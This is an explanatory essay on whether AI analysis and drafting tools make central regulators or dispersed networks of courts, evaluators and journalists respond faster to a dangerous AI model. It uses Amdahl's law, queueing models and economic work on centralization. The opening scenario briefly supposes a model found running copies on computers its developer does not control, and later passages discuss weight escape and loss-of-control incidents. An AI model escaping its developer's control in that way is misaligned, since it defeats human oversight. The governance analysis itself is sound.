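# Whether AI decision tools speed up central authorities more than pluralist networks

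## What response time is and who is being compared

Proposals for governing advanced AI differ on who should have the power to stop a dangerous system. Some people want one body to have the last word, and others want many separate bodies that check one another. Part of the disagreement is about speed, because supporters of a single authority argue that it can act while separate bodies are still talking.

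Suppose a company releases an AI model, and weeks later the model is found to be helping people make a pathogen, or copies of it are found running on computers the company doesn't control. In a centralized arrangement, a national regulator spots the signs, decides what to do and orders a shutdown. In a pluralist one, an outside tester publishes a warning, journalists report it, a cloud provider cuts off access and a court grants an injunction, in any order. All of these bodies can now use AI for some of their reading, analysis and drafting, and that could change which arrangement stops the model sooner.

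A central authority here means one body whose decision binds the rest, such as a national executive, a ruling party or a single AI regulator. A pluralist network means many independent bodies that watch and check one another, such as courts, legislatures, regulators, companies, evaluators (organisations that test AI models for dangerous abilities), journalists and researchers. AI decision tools are AI systems that help an institution monitor events, analyse information, draft texts or choose between options, while a person or committee still makes the final decision. *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies* (Bullock, Hammond and Krier, 2025) describes an inventory, begun in 2023, of more than 1,000 uses of AI in the US federal government. Most of the entries fit this description, because they produce or condense data, make predictions or support an official's decision. The inventory predates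 capable AI agents, so the share of work that AI does on its own has probably grown since.

The centralization case holds that one authority should control advanced AI because dispersed checks would act too late. An industrial accident unfolds over hours or days, whereas an AI malfunction could cross connected networks in minutes, according to *The need for crisis preparedness as an arm of AI governance*. AI Impacts' *Argument for AI x-risk from loss of control through speed* raises the general worry that events could move too fast for people to notice problems and respond while they are still small. If the technology favours attackers over defenders, waiting for the first harm is already a mistake, and the forum post *Would concentration of power be bad given offense dominant* argues that dangerous systems would then have to pass through a central authority before anyone else got them.

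Response time matters largely because of the prospect of a fast takeoff, which here means a rise from roughly human-level AI to far more capable AI within months or less. Other sources use different timescales. In the philosopher Nick Bostrom's scheme, as *Superintelligence 6* summarises it, "fast" means minutes to days, and a rise over months or years is moderate. AI 2027's *Takeoff Forecast* uses a scale of months to years. A regulator that needs two months to respond would be too late for Bostrom's fast takeoff but might be in time for a slower one.

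Speed is also only one consideration. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* looks at merging Western efforts to build artificial general intelligence. It finds the overall balance of benefits and harms very unclear, but leans against a merger because it would concentrate power. Someone could accept every claim about speed in the case for centralization and still reject centralization for that reason.

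### The steps of a response

Response time is the time from the start of a problem to effective action. It has five parts: detecting the problem, analyzing what it is and how bad it could get, drafting an order or rule, getting the required people to approve it, and executing it. Drafting and approval together make up the decision.

Response time starts when the problem begins, which can be well before anyone reports it. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) found that detection currently relies on tests before release and monitoring by the developers themselves, with little outside checking. Reporting rules can add further delay. According to *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026), all four kinds of "serious incident" in the EU AI Act require harm to have already happened,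 with a partial exception for breaches of fundamental rights. Under SB 53, California's law on frontier models, the escape of a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) counts as a critical safety incident only if death, injury or property damage follows. A developer might therefore see the weights leave its servers on day 1 and have no duty to report the escape under that heading until somebody gets hurt on day 60. Scanning the logs faster would not shorten that delay, but changing what triggers a report would. Gomez and colleagues propose immediate escalation for a short list of events, including weight theft, modeled on the international health rules that require countries to report any case of smallpox.

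After an event has been analyzed, people often argue about whether it is an emergency before they approve a response. Somani and colleagues found no clear thresholds for when a loss of control over an AI system should trigger an emergency response. Without a clear threshold, the response can be delayed even when the analysis is correct.

Slow execution can also cancel the gains from earlier steps. Bullock and colleagues mention a field evaluation of a government fraud-detection system. The model correctly identified fraudulent firms, and inspectors confirmed that the firms did not exist. But the tax department followed up slowly and inconsistently because it had no process for tracking the flags and acting on them.

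### How much faster the whole process gets

In an invented example, a central authority needs 100 days to respond to a dangerous model. AI decision tools then make detection, analysis and drafting ten times faster, but approval and execution take as long as before.

| Step | Days without AI | Days with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | 10 | 1 |
| Analysis | 20 | 2 |
| Drafting | 20 | 2 |
| Approval | 40 | 40 |
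| Execution | 10 | 10 |
| Total | 100 | 55 |

A tenfold improvement in half the work has made the whole response about 1.8 times faster. The general rule is Amdahl's law, after the computer architect Gene Amdahl, who in 1967 made the argument about adding processors to a computer:

overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Here p is the share of the original time that the improvement affects, and s is how many times faster that share becomes. In the example, p is 0.5 and s is 10, so the overall speedup is 1 / (0.5 + 0.05), or about 1.8. However large s is, the speedup cannot exceed 1 / (1 − p), which is 2 in this case, so the response would still take at least 50 days.

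Approval took up 40% of the time before and takes up 73% now, making it the bottleneck, the step that limits the whole process however fast the other steps become. Making the tools a hundred times faster instead of ten would save another four and a half days, while halving the approval time would save twenty. Response time therefore depends heavily on veto points, the people or bodies that have to agree before a decision can take effect, and on whether AI changes how long they need.

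*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) gives an example of a delay that no analyst could have shortened. The US Food and Drug Administration held its key meeting on emergency approval of the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine almost a month after the trial results came out. One possible reason is that the agency has to announce such meetings at least 15 days in advance. Better software would not shorten a notice period set by law.

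The value of p is not obvious either. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) applies Amdahl's formula to work that people do with AI agents, and treats the novel part of a task, which still needs human judgement, as the share that cannot be sped up. An unprecedented emergency presumably contains a lot of novelty. If AI could take over only 30 of the 100 days in the example instead of 50, the response would still take 73 days. The share AI can take over should grow as models improve, though better models do not by themselves remove a required signature.

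The same arithmetic looks more hopeful if the extra capacity is used to do more in the same time, a reading that *The Novelty Bottleneck* credits to Gustafson's law. An agency with ten times the analytic capacity could watch ten times as many models while responding to each no faster than before. For detection, that may be the larger gain, because a problem nobody notices never gets a response.

### When the slow steps change as well

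Amdahl's law keeps the approval step at 40 days, and it may not stay there. If drafts take a tenth of the time to write, more of them will probably arrive, and the people who approve them have the same number of hours. Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, model this with queueing theory. The average wait before anyone looks at a task is a product of three terms:

waiting time = ρ/(1 − ρ) × (1 + c²)/2 × average handling time

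The symbol ρ stands for the share of the reviewers' capacity already in use, and c measures how much handling times vary around their average. The congestion term ρ/(1 − ρ) adds most of the delay, rising from 4 when reviewers are busy 80% of the time to 9 at 90% and 19 at 95%. A fairly small rise in work can therefore double the backlog of a committee that is already stretched. AI drafts also tend to raise c, because most go through quickly but a few contain errors that later take a long time to repair. In the model, AI relieves an overloaded team only if it handles enough of the tasks and if reviewing its drafts and repairing the errors that slip through takes less human time than doing the work by hand.

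This is theoretical. The invented authority's approval time would have to rise from 40 days to 85 to cancel the whole gain.

He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, found evidence of the pressure on reviewers at a software company. They followed 802 developers at the firm, whose technology chief announced in June 2025 that AI should double developers' output within a year. By April 2026, output per developer, which the firm measured in completed code changes, had nearly doubled. The load on each reviewer also doubled. Automated review came to cover more of the code than human review did, and human reviewers increasingly approved changes without comment. The number of changes that developers later had to undo stayed flat, so quality held up by that measure.

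The company sped up by letting software do much of the checking. A ministry or a court can do the same only where the law allows it, and approving a shutdown order without comment is more serious than approving a bug fix that way. The firm's conditions were also unusually favourable, with no limits on spending for AI tools. The mechanism carries over to government, but probably not the size of the gain.

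### Faster, faster-growing and fast enough

Three questions get mixed up in this debate: which side is faster now, which side gains more from AI, and which side is fast enough. They can have different answers. The hypothetical central authority in the example goes from 100 days to 55 with AI. If a hypothetical pluralist network goes from 200 days to 80, the network gains more, with a speed-up of 2.5 times compared with 1.8, but the central authority is still faster.

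Whether either fact matters depends on the window, the time within which a response must take effect to make a difference. If the window is 30 days, both sides miss it with or without AI. If it is 70 days, AI gives the centre an advantage, because the centre now responds in time and the network still does not. If it is 120 days, AI removes the centre's advantage, because the network, which used to be late, now responds in time too. The argument from speed applies only if the window falls between the two response times. If both sides are in time or both are late, a lead of 25 or even 250 days makes no difference.

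The time available to respond can also shrink. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine the last century's events happening ten times faster, with the Cuban Missile Crisis over in 31 hours and President Kennedy deciding how to reply to the Soviet ultimatum in 20 minutes. They expect AI to speed up technology far more than it speeds up people and institutions. An institution that still takes the same time to respond would then be slower relative to events.

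Response time is harder to measure for a network than for a single authority. If any one member can stop the danger, as a cloud provider might by cutting off access, the network's response time is that of its quickest capable member. If several members have to agree, it is closer to that of the slowest. The same network's response time can therefore vary greatly from one kind of problem to another.

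### Mixed systems, and institutions as information processors

Most real systems mix the two forms. For example, a central authority that relies on developers to report trouble combines dispersed detection with central approval. The research organisation RAND runs exercises that simulate a committee of the US National Security Council meeting over a crisis in frontier AI. The committee is about as central as any body in the US government, but its members argue over the response before recommending one. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025) notes that China's national emergency plan of February 2025 lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and epidemics. The list calls for "mass monitoring and prevention", which no single office can do. In *AI as Social Technology*, a 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Henry Farrell and Cosma Shalizi quote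 the political scientist Charles Lindblom, who thought that explicit central coordination might be only a small part of all coordination, with the rest coming from people adjusting to one another. It is therefore often useful to compare systems step by step, looking at who detects a problem, who has to agree on the response and who carries it out.

The two forms also differ in the information available to them. *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues, 2025) treats markets, bureaucracies and democracies as technologies for processing information. Each condenses what millions of people know and want into a usable summary. A market produces prices (Friedrich Hayek's example), an election produces a result, and a bureaucracy produces categories and statistics such as gross domestic product. Without such summaries, an institution with limited processing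 capacity could not act on a large society. Processing capacity here means the amount of information a decision-maker can take in and use in one round of decisions.

Summaries also lose information, and different institutions lose different parts of it. Market prices can leave out the harm from carbon emissions. According to Farrell and colleagues, central banks reduced the financial economy to a few key variables and paid little attention to the housing market, where the trouble behind the 2008 crisis was building up. Response time therefore depends on what an institution's summaries contain as well as how quickly it reads them. A tool that read the central banks' usual variables ten times faster would have found nothing new, but one that examined the mortgages themselves might have detected the trouble.

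## The case that AI removes the limits on central control

Some people expect AI to speed up central authorities more than dispersed actors, some expect the reverse, and others think incentives and required approvals will slow both. Those who expect the centre to gain more start from two old objections to central planning, that a planner can't gather the necessary knowledge and couldn't process it all anyway. If AI overcomes both problems, a central authority could use what people all over a country know without leaving the decisions to them.

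### Two limits on planners

In the 1930s the economists Oskar Lange and Abba Lerner argued that a planning board with enough information could run an economy efficiently by setting prices and production targets. Hayek (1945), in *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, replied that no board would ever have the information. He granted that a panel of experts might command the best scientific knowledge, but they would lack knowledge of particular times and places, such as a shipper's knowledge of which steamers are about to sail half empty. Some of this knowledge is tacit, meaning that people on the spot have not written it down or cannot easily put it into words. Statistics leave it out because statisticians have to lump together things that differ in location and quality, and those differences may matter a great deal for a specific decision.

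Hayek's argument was partly about speed, because he thought economic problems arise only when something changes and the main task is to adapt quickly. If people first had to report to a central board and then wait for its orders, their knowledge would be out of date by the time they could act. He concluded that the person on the spot should decide, using prices to learn the little they need to know about the rest of the world. When tin becomes scarce, its users see the price rise and use less, without needing to know whether a mine has closed or somebody has found a new use for tin. Hayek compared the task of bringing dispersed knowledge to one authority with the task of giving individuals the extra knowledge they need to fit their plans together, and AI could make either one easier.

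The other limit is people's capacity to think through their options. In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), Herbert Simon argued that people lack the computing capacity that economic theory assumed. In chess, for example, sixteen moves in the middle of a game, eight by each player, allow about 10^24 variations. Simon found that a player who looks only for clearly won positions can manage by examining fewer than 100. People cope by simplifying, and often take the first option that is good enough. Someone selling a house might decide that $15,000 is acceptable and take the first offer above it.

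AI could remove one of these limits and leave the other. Even with unlimited computing power, a planner would not know about a half-empty steamer that nobody had reported. And a planner who received reports on every steamer in the world would not have time to read them without that computing power.

### How delay grows with size

An obvious answer to Simon is to hire more people and divide the reading among them. In *The Organization of Decentralized Information Processing*, Radner (1993) studied how well that works by treating managers as processors of limited capacity. He judged an organisation by how many managers it needs and by the delay between receiving information and implementing a decision. That delay is response time minus the time it takes someone to notice the problem.

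Suppose that 1,000 local offices each report a number and somebody needs the total. One manager who adds the numbers one at a time needs 999 steps. If enough managers work at once, each adding a pair, the 1,000 numbers become 500, then 250, and the total is ready after 10 rounds. For n offices, the number of rounds is log₂ n, rounded up, a result surveyed in *Hierarchical computation of the resource allocation problem* (Van Zandt, 1994). A million offices would need only 20 rounds. Delay in a well-organised hierarchy therefore grows with the size of the hierarchy, but much more slowly.

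Radner also counted the time managers spend reading each other's messages, so extra managers save time but add to the total work. Garicano and Prat (2011), in *Organizational Economics with Cognitive Costs*, point out that Radner's fastest hierarchies give some raw data even to the top manager, who would otherwise sit idle until the subordinates report.

Delay matters because conditions change while a decision is being made. Van Zandt's survey compares two ways of dividing a budget among many units. With 1,024 units, a single central office needs 4 + log₂ 1,024 = 14 periods to collect the data and work out the allocation. If it instead delegates to 32 divisions of 32 units each, a division needs only 9 periods to divide its own share, so it uses information that is 5 periods fresher. But the central office now gets its information through the divisions, and that information is 18 periods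 old by the time it decides.

AI would presumably make every manager in such a hierarchy faster. Van Zandt (2002), in *Structure and Returns to Scale of Real-Time Hierarchical Resource Allocation*, a preliminary draft, modelled the effect of faster managers. In his model, the value of an office's decisions is multiplied by b^L, where L is the age of its information and b is a number between 0 and 1 that is lower when the environment changes faster. If b is 0.9 and the information is 10 periods old, about 35% of the value is left. If managers then work twice as fast, the information is only 5 periods old and 59% is left. Because less value is lost to delay, the best hierarchy becomes larger and more centralized. This result is about the most direct theoretical support for the case that AI removes the limits on central control.

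By the same formula, the centre loses this gain if events speed up as well. If as much changes in one period as used to change in two, b falls to 0.81, and the value after 5 periods is back at 35%. Van Zandt noted that the two trends have opposite effects, and that faster information processing tends to bring a faster-changing environment. If AI speeds up events more than institutions, as MacAskill and Moorhouse expect, then in the model, smaller organisations that delegate more do better. Garicano and Prat similarly argue that a complete summary of old information is especially useless in turbulent times.

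### Headquarters and local managers

The economists Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025) make the fullest case that AI favours central control in their chapter *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*. They ask whether a business's headquarters or its local managers should own its assets, and how AI changes the answer.

One example is a chain of cafes. Each cafe has physical assets, such as ovens, and a manager who knows the neighbourhood's tastes. Contracts can't cover every eventuality, so headquarters and managers bargain over the proceeds afterwards. Each side's effort beforehand depends on what it expects to get from that bargaining. Ownership matters because it determines what people can do if the talks fail. A manager who owns her ovens can carry on alone, so she has more reason to learn what the neighbourhood likes.

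Two numbers describe the trade-off:

- λ is the coordination gain. It is the factor by which extra effort becomes more valuable when headquarters directs the cafes together. If λ is 1, there is no gain.
- α is local autonomy, the share of the value of her extra effort that a manager could realise without headquarters. It runs from 0 to 1.

With two managers and knowledge that moves freely, central ownership is certain to produce more if λ is greater than 1 + 3α. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig give several reasons why a centre might coordinate well. One is that ten managers need only ten links to a headquarters, but would need 90 to each other if each direction counts separately.

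The result changes if the managers' knowledge is tacit and they can't pass it on. Even if headquarters owns the ovens in both cafes, it can't use those in the second without the second manager. Owning them adds nothing to what headquarters and the first manager can produce together, so the coordination gain disappears, while central ownership still removes the managers' reason to make an extra effort. Local ownership therefore produces more, however large λ would otherwise have been, so the incentive argument reaches the same conclusion as Hayek.

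Brynjolfsson and Hitzig argue that AI makes much of this knowledge transferable. It turns paper archives into searchable records and learns experts' habits from transcripts and recordings of their work. It also finds patterns that nobody on site knew about, for instance in fraud detection. Once headquarters can own the knowledge as well as the ovens, the first condition applies again and a large enough λ favours central control.

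An earlier essay by Brynjolfsson and Benzell (2018), *The Centralization of Information and Authority in the Digital Economy*, illustrates this step with a numerical example. A wholesaler and a retailer each put in effort, and at first they split the revenue equally because each has information the other needs. Both hold back a little effort, and their joint surplus after costs is 3/16, which they share equally. Then the wholesaler learns to predict local demand as well as the retailer can. It hires the retailer's labour at cost and asks for the efficient amount of effort. The joint surplus rises by a third, to 1/4, and all of it goes to the wholesaler.

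So efficiency rises, but the local retailer loses all its bargaining power. The retailer could also gather less new local knowledge, since it no longer profits from finding anything out. The calculation avoids that problem by assuming the wholesaler can contract for exactly the effort it wants, which is harder when nobody at the wholesaler knows yet what there is to look for.

### How many units headquarters can process

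Even with every fact in its files, headquarters can only take in so much. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig represent Simon's limit with a number K, the number of units that headquarters can process, out of N units in total. Central ownership is then certain to win if

λ > (N/K) × (1 + α(N + 1)/(N − 1))

The formula comes from adding up the managers' incentives. In the bargaining, what a manager can achieve together with headquarters has a weight of (N − 1)/(2(N + 1)), and what she can achieve alone has a weight of 1/2. Under central ownership, K of the managers each get the first weight multiplied by λ. Under local ownership, all N managers each get the first weight plus α times the second. Central ownership gives the larger total when λ is greater than the right-hand side of the formula.

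With ten units and α at 0.3, the condition looks like this:

| Units headquarters can process | λ must exceed |
|---|---|
| 2 | 6.8 |
| 5 | 2.7 |
| 8 | 1.7 |
| 10 | 1.4 |

A headquarters that can follow two cafes is sure to be the better owner only if coordination makes extra effort almost seven times as valuable. For one that can follow eight, the multiple needed is less than two. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig think AI is raising K quickly. When they wrote, a model could already take in several hundred to a couple of thousand pages at once, whereas some estimates put conscious human reasoning as low as 60 bits per second.

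K matters mostly in relation to N, though. If AI lets headquarters process eight units instead of two, but the number of units that need watching rises from 10 to 40, the threshold falls only from 6.8 to 6.6. An authority that oversees AI systems could easily be in that position, because AI increases both the amount of information it can process and the amount it has to process.

The condition is sufficient but not necessary, because it covers only the managers' incentives and omits that headquarters also works harder when it owns everything. Central ownership can therefore be better even when λ is below the threshold, so a λ of 3 with K at 2 doesn't prove that local ownership is better. The fall from 6.8 to 1.7 shows how much easier it becomes to guarantee that central ownership is better, but not the point at which it becomes better.

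The model also probably overstates how steep the fall is, because it assigns no value to what headquarters and a unit's manager could do together if headquarters owns the unit but can't process it. A real company that could follow only two of its ten cafes would presumably let the other eight managers run their own cafes. If those eight kept the value they have without coordination, the same algebra would give thresholds of about 2.8 and 1.5 instead of 6.8 and 1.7. More capacity would still help the centre, but much less.

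### From efficient ownership to fast government

This model compares how much value two ownership arrangements produce. It doesn't include time, so applying it to how fast a government responds requires an inference that Brynjolfsson and Hitzig don't make.

The inference is fairly reasonable. Suppose the ten units are AI companies and the headquarters is a national regulator. The coordination gain might be the benefit of stopping the same dangerous practice at all ten companies at once, and local autonomy might be how much good a company's own safety team can do without the regulator. A regulator that can follow eight companies will catch problems it would miss if it followed two. But K is how much headquarters can process in one round of decisions, so a larger K increases coverage without making the round shorter.

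The cafe example also lacks veto points. The owner of ten cafes can tell them what to do, while a regulator may need a minister's signature or a court order. In the invented authority, approval took 40 of the 100 days needed to respond, and no value of K changes that. The inference works best for a government that has few veto points and struggles mainly to keep up with information. That information also has to be true, and subordinates who fear the centre may have reasons to falsify it.

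Brynjolfsson and Hitzig discuss several limits to their argument. Laws may require a human decision, and people may want a human judge or pilot even where the law doesn't require one. Signals take time to travel, so a rover on Mars, several minutes from Earth by radio, has to act on its own. AI systems also do worse than people in rare situations with little past data, and a new kind of AI emergency would be one. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig expect this human advantage to shrink, and progress since they wrote has been in that direction.

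They concede in passing that local decisions may be better in periods of turbulence, innovation or uncertainty, because quick reactions to local information are then especially valuable. They cite as evidence the performance of smaller companies after recessions and during the COVID-19 pandemic. They also say that the transition may be long and that centralization may not rise steadily during it. These qualifications matter little to a theory about the long-run shape of an economy, but the first matters a lot to a dispute about who should respond to dangerous AI, because a sudden jump in AI capabilities would bring turbulence, innovation and uncertainty all at once.

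AI could also help local managers coordinate better without giving up control, if it makes headquarters' own information easy to share with them. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig acknowledge this, but they expect the centre to keep its advantage where units depend heavily on one another. In the final chapter's abstract, they write that powerful AI "can shift" the best place for control, which is slightly more cautious than the draft's "shifts".

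### Evidence from retailing

Most of the evidence in the chapter comes from shops. In the 1980s the biscuit chain Mrs. Fields Cookies built an expert system, a program that applied rules from headquarters to each store's situation. It used live forecasts of customer traffic to tell store managers when to mix dough, which varieties to push, whether to call in more staff and when to hand out free samples. The co-founder Debbi Fields described the system's purpose to a magazine in 1987: "We have removed the decision-making process from the store level."

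Walmart did something similar on a much larger scale. From 1987 it linked its stores by satellite to headquarters in Bentonville, Arkansas, where managers could then see each product's sales in real time. By 1991 a system called Retail Link was generating replenishment orders for each store. Managers at headquarters chose what every store stocked and how much of it.

These two cases do show decisions moving to the centre and becoming faster. A system that reorders stock automatically is faster than a store manager doing it by hand. But selling biscuits and household goods is repetitive work with plentiful data, and the owner needs nobody's permission to change an order. These are close to the best conditions for central decision-making.

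The wider figures are consistent with Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's model but harder to interpret. The four largest US retailers' share of their sector rose from less than 15% in the 1970s to more than 40% by the time of the chapter. Retailers with fewer than 100 employees took more than half of retail spending in 1982 and about a quarter in 2017. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig also cite research that links heavy spending on information technology to larger firms and more concentrated industries. But market share measures firm size, and a large chain can still let its store managers decide a lot. Nearly all of the change also happened before AI systems could read a document and draft a reply.

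Older research on information technology pointed the other way. Van Zandt and Radner (1999), in *Real-Time Decentralized Information Processing and Returns to Scale*, cite two studies co-authored by Brynjolfsson. The first, from 1994, linked the technology to smaller firms, and the second, from 1998, linked it to more decentralized decisions within firms. Van Zandt and Radner suggest that computers also made each firm's competitive environment change faster, which favours local decisions, or that firms in fast-changing markets both delegated more and bought more computers. They left the question open. The record of the last computer revolution is therefore mixed, and it would be risky to forecast AI's effects from the retail numbers alone.

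### The political version

In the Oman Observer's *Can democracy survive AI?* (2025), the political scientist Ian Bremmer applies a related argument to states. Two decades earlier, he had described the link between a country's openness and its stability as a J-curve. Closed autocracies, on the short left arm of the J, are fairly stable because they are closed, while mature democracies, on the tall right arm, are stable because they are open. Countries in between are the most likely to break down under stress.

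Bremmer now thinks that technology changes the shape of the J curve. The early internet helped open systems by spreading information to citizens, but large datasets, surveillance and recommendation algorithms later gave more power to whoever controlled them. He expects AI to flatten the J into a shallow U at first, making both tightly closed and very open societies more fragile. As AI improves and control over the best models becomes concentrated, the curve could become an inverted J, with closed systems more stable than open ones. China's government would have better tools of repression, and the United States would drift toward rule by a small group of technology owners. Bremmer thinks this can be avoided only if decentralized open-source models prevail, and in 2025 he thought closed models had the momentum.

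His column touches on speed when he warns that transparency, pluralism and checks and balances could become liabilities when change is rapid, but his curve measures stability. A government can survive for decades by suppressing its critics and still be slow to notice that a laboratory has lost control of a model. Surveillance that finds dissidents would help there only if it also covered the laboratory. The column is also a forecast without data. In the first stage of that forecast, AI weakens closed systems too, which gives little support for centralizing now.

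In a 2023 essay for Project Syndicate, the economist Daron Acemoglu argues that the hope of AI helping planners match or beat the market is a superficial answer to Hayek. Even if an AI could do all the calculations, a central authority might use them badly. His example is the famine that killed five million Ukrainians in the early 1930s. In his view, Stalin had enough information to know what he was doing and used it to extract as much grain as possible. AI that sped up planning would have let a government with the same aims extract the grain sooner.

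Acemoglu also argues that Hayek cared about the creation of information as much as its use. Because Hayek wrote that local knowledge cannot enter into statistics, Acemoglu concludes that even an all-powerful language model couldn't deal with it. That conclusion seems hasty. Hayek objected that statistics lump unlike things together, but a language model can read the original messages, logs and transcripts. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig have the stronger argument on this point. Acemoglu is more convincing about information that doesn't exist yet, such as what customers would pay for a product nobody has offered them, or how well an untried safeguard would perform. A central authority can read such results quickly, but only after someone has run the experiment.

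In the essay, Acemoglu worries more about companies. He points out that Google and Microsoft, which led AI development when he was writing, were in the business of centralizing information, and he could easily imagine a large share of humanity getting its information from one model. Markets might then stop processing information in the decentralized way that Hayek valued. Acemoglu still wants decentralization, but he thinks preserving it may take regulation, which Hayek's followers have usually opposed.

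## The case that AI speeds up dispersed actors more

Acemoglu thinks decentralization may need regulation to protect it from AI, whereas the economist Avi Goldfarb thinks AI could itself move decisions away from the center. In *Artificial intelligence and decentralization* (2025), a comment on Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's chapter, Goldfarb accepts that AI may centralize power in the way they describe. But he also sees forces working in the other direction. AI could pass headquarters' knowledge to local managers, it lets one person do what used to take a department, and it may spread quickly.

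### Knowledge that moves outward

In the cafe example, the local manager knows things that headquarters doesn't, and AI lets headquarters learn them. But Goldfarb points out that in franchises, headquarters often has the unwritten know-how about marketing and supply chains, while many of the local outlet's decisions follow a manual. If AI makes headquarters' know-how easy to copy, a restaurant owner could forecast demand and manage stock as well as a chain does, and might no longer need the chain.

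Something similar could happen in public oversight. A national regulator's staff know which records to ask for and how companies tend to stall, while staff at a small state agency or a newspaper mostly don't. An AI model that had learned how investigations work could bring their skills closer to the regulator's. They might then find problems without waiting for the regulator, although neither Goldfarb's argument nor the one he is answering measures time.

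Brynjolfsson and Hitzig accept that knowledge can flow outward, but they expect the centre to keep its advantage where units depend heavily on one another. In their two-manager case, central ownership is certain to produce more if the coordination gain, λ, is greater than 1 + 3α, where α is local autonomy. Suppose λ is 2. If α is 0.2, the threshold is 1.6 and central ownership is certain to produce more. If AI gives managers enough of headquarters' know-how to raise α to 0.5, the threshold rises to 2.5 and that result is no longer certain. But α can't exceed 1, so the threshold can't exceed 4, and with a coordination gain above 4 central ownership produces more however capable the managers become. For smaller gains, the argument depends on α staying low, which Goldfarb doubts.

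The model also assumes that a manager can work alone or with headquarters, but that two managers can't work together without headquarters. That is a fair simplification for a chain of cafes, but it leaves out the cooperation that a pluralist network depends on, such as a court, a newspaper and an evaluator working together without the regulator.

Goldfarb gives online platforms as an example of coordination without central ownership. Amazon's marketplace and Shopify provide logistics, payments and data analysis to millions of small sellers, who still make their own business decisions. Ten sellers need only ten links to a platform, as many as ten managers need to a headquarters. *Hivemind* (2026) proposes a design with no central hub, in which a worker's AI agent can query the memory of a colleague's agent. Know-how stays with its owner, and others use it on demand. The links run between people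 who trust each other, which may limit how far the system can spread. Older research on organisations holds that no technical system can replace trust, because people don't share what they know without it.

Evidence that AI strengthens individuals is easier to find. Goldfarb cites an experiment in which individuals with AI matched teams without it in an innovation challenge. Patrick Collison, a co-founder of the payments company Stripe, observes in remarks quoted in Cowen's *The economics of agents* (2026) that companies profit from customers' limited attention, for instance by selling overpriced insurance at the end of a booking. He expects personal agents to make customers somewhat harder to exploit. AI could similarly help a lone researcher get through a thousand pages of a company's safety documents. But a central authority will have AI as well. The experiment suggests that small actors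 with AI can catch up with large ones that lack it, but doesn't show who gains more when both have it.

This case depends on small actors getting good AI soon. Goldfarb is optimistic because ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months, and by late 2024 about 40% of American adults under 65 used generative AI. His optimism depends on several models continuing to compete. Windows on Theory's *All Watched Over* (2026) is more pessimistic, because AI systems are growing larger and moving into bigger data centres, whereas computers in the 1970s were getting smaller and more widely distributed. Goldfarb also warns that wide access makes cyberattacks and advanced weapons easier, so it would increase the number of threats as well as the number of people watching for them.

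### Early alarms and late action

A network can notice a problem quickly even if each of its members is slow. Suppose 20 organisations independently watch a company's models, and each would take 40 days on average to notice a certain problem. Assume the waiting times are exponential, so a watcher that hasn't yet noticed the problem has the same chance of noticing it each day. Each watcher then notices at a rate of 1/40 per day. The combined rate is 20/40 per day, so the first watcher notices after 2 days on average.

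Now suppose that each member takes 60 days on average to act after the alarm, again with exponential waiting times. If k of the n members have to act, the average time until enough of them have done so is

60 × (1/n + 1/(n − 1) + … + 1/(n − k + 1))

While all 20 are still deciding, the quickest needs 60/20 = 3 days. The next takes another 60/19 days, or slightly more than 3. The gaps lengthen as fewer members remain, and the last one alone adds 60 days. Fifteen members have acted after about 79 days and all 20 after about 216, so the last five take longer than the first fifteen. With the 2 days for the alarm, the totals are:

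| Members who must act | Days without AI | Days if AI halves every time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 2.5 |
| 5 | 19 | 9 |
| 11 | 48 | 24 |
| 15 | 81 | 40 |
| 20 | 218 | 109 |

The number of members who must agree can matter more than the tools they use. AI that doubles everyone's speed cuts the time for a unanimous response from 218 days to 109. Requiring only 15 members to agree cuts it to 81 days without any AI. To match that while still requiring unanimity, the tools would have to make every member about 2.7 times as fast. Better detection hardly helps, since even instant detection would save only 2 days.

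The hypothetical central authority described earlier, which took 55 days with AI instead of 100, would be faster than this network if all 20 members had to act, but slower if 15 were enough. The ranking can therefore depend on how many members must act, although these made-up numbers aren't evidence about real institutions.

But a network can't always choose its decision rule. If 20 hosting companies each run a copy of a dangerous model, all 20 have to switch it off, even if they've agreed that a majority is enough. An order that binds all 20 replaces their separate decisions with one, which is a large part of central authority's appeal.

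Other problems allow partial action, so actors don't have to wait for one another. Cosmos Institute's *When Decentralization Fails* describes how a medical licensing body could refuse to certify practices built on an unsafe AI tool, an insurer could raise its price, and a procurement officer could decline to buy the tool, each without the others' consent. The article takes the idea from the political economist Elinor Ostrom, who argued that cities, regions and countries should cut carbon emissions in parallel because waiting for a global agreement increased the risk for everyone.

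The 2-day alarm also depends on the watchers being independent. If they use four AI models, and everyone with the same model notices the problem at the same moment, the network in effect has four watchers and the alarm comes after 10 days. If AI makes each watcher twice as fast but all 20 rely on one model, the alarm comes after 20 days, ten times as long as they would take working independently without AI. Assuming exponential waiting times also favors the network, because it gives every watcher some chance of success on the first day. If the evidence took three weeks to build up, even a thousand watchers couldn't raise the alarm sooner.

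### Bargaining between personal agents

Much of the delay in reaching agreement comes from finding the people affected, learning what they want and getting them to accept terms. In *Coasean Bargaining at Scale*, Séb Krier proposes giving that work to personal AI agents. He leads a policy team at Google DeepMind but wrote the essay in a personal capacity. The title refers to the economist Ronald Coase, who argued that a polluter and a neighbour could settle their conflict privately if bargaining took little time, effort or money. It usually takes too much, so a government imposes one rule on everybody.

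In one of Krier's examples, the agent of a family whose child has asthma announces a price for driving a diesel truck down their street, and the delivery company's agent works out whether to pay or take another route. In another, a factory wants to increase its emissions, and the agents of 10,000 residents instantly form a coalition that names a single price. In the 20-member network, agents like these would shorten the 60 days that each member needs to act, provided the members let their agents make binding commitments for them. If each member's board still has to approve the deal, the agents speed up only the negotiation.

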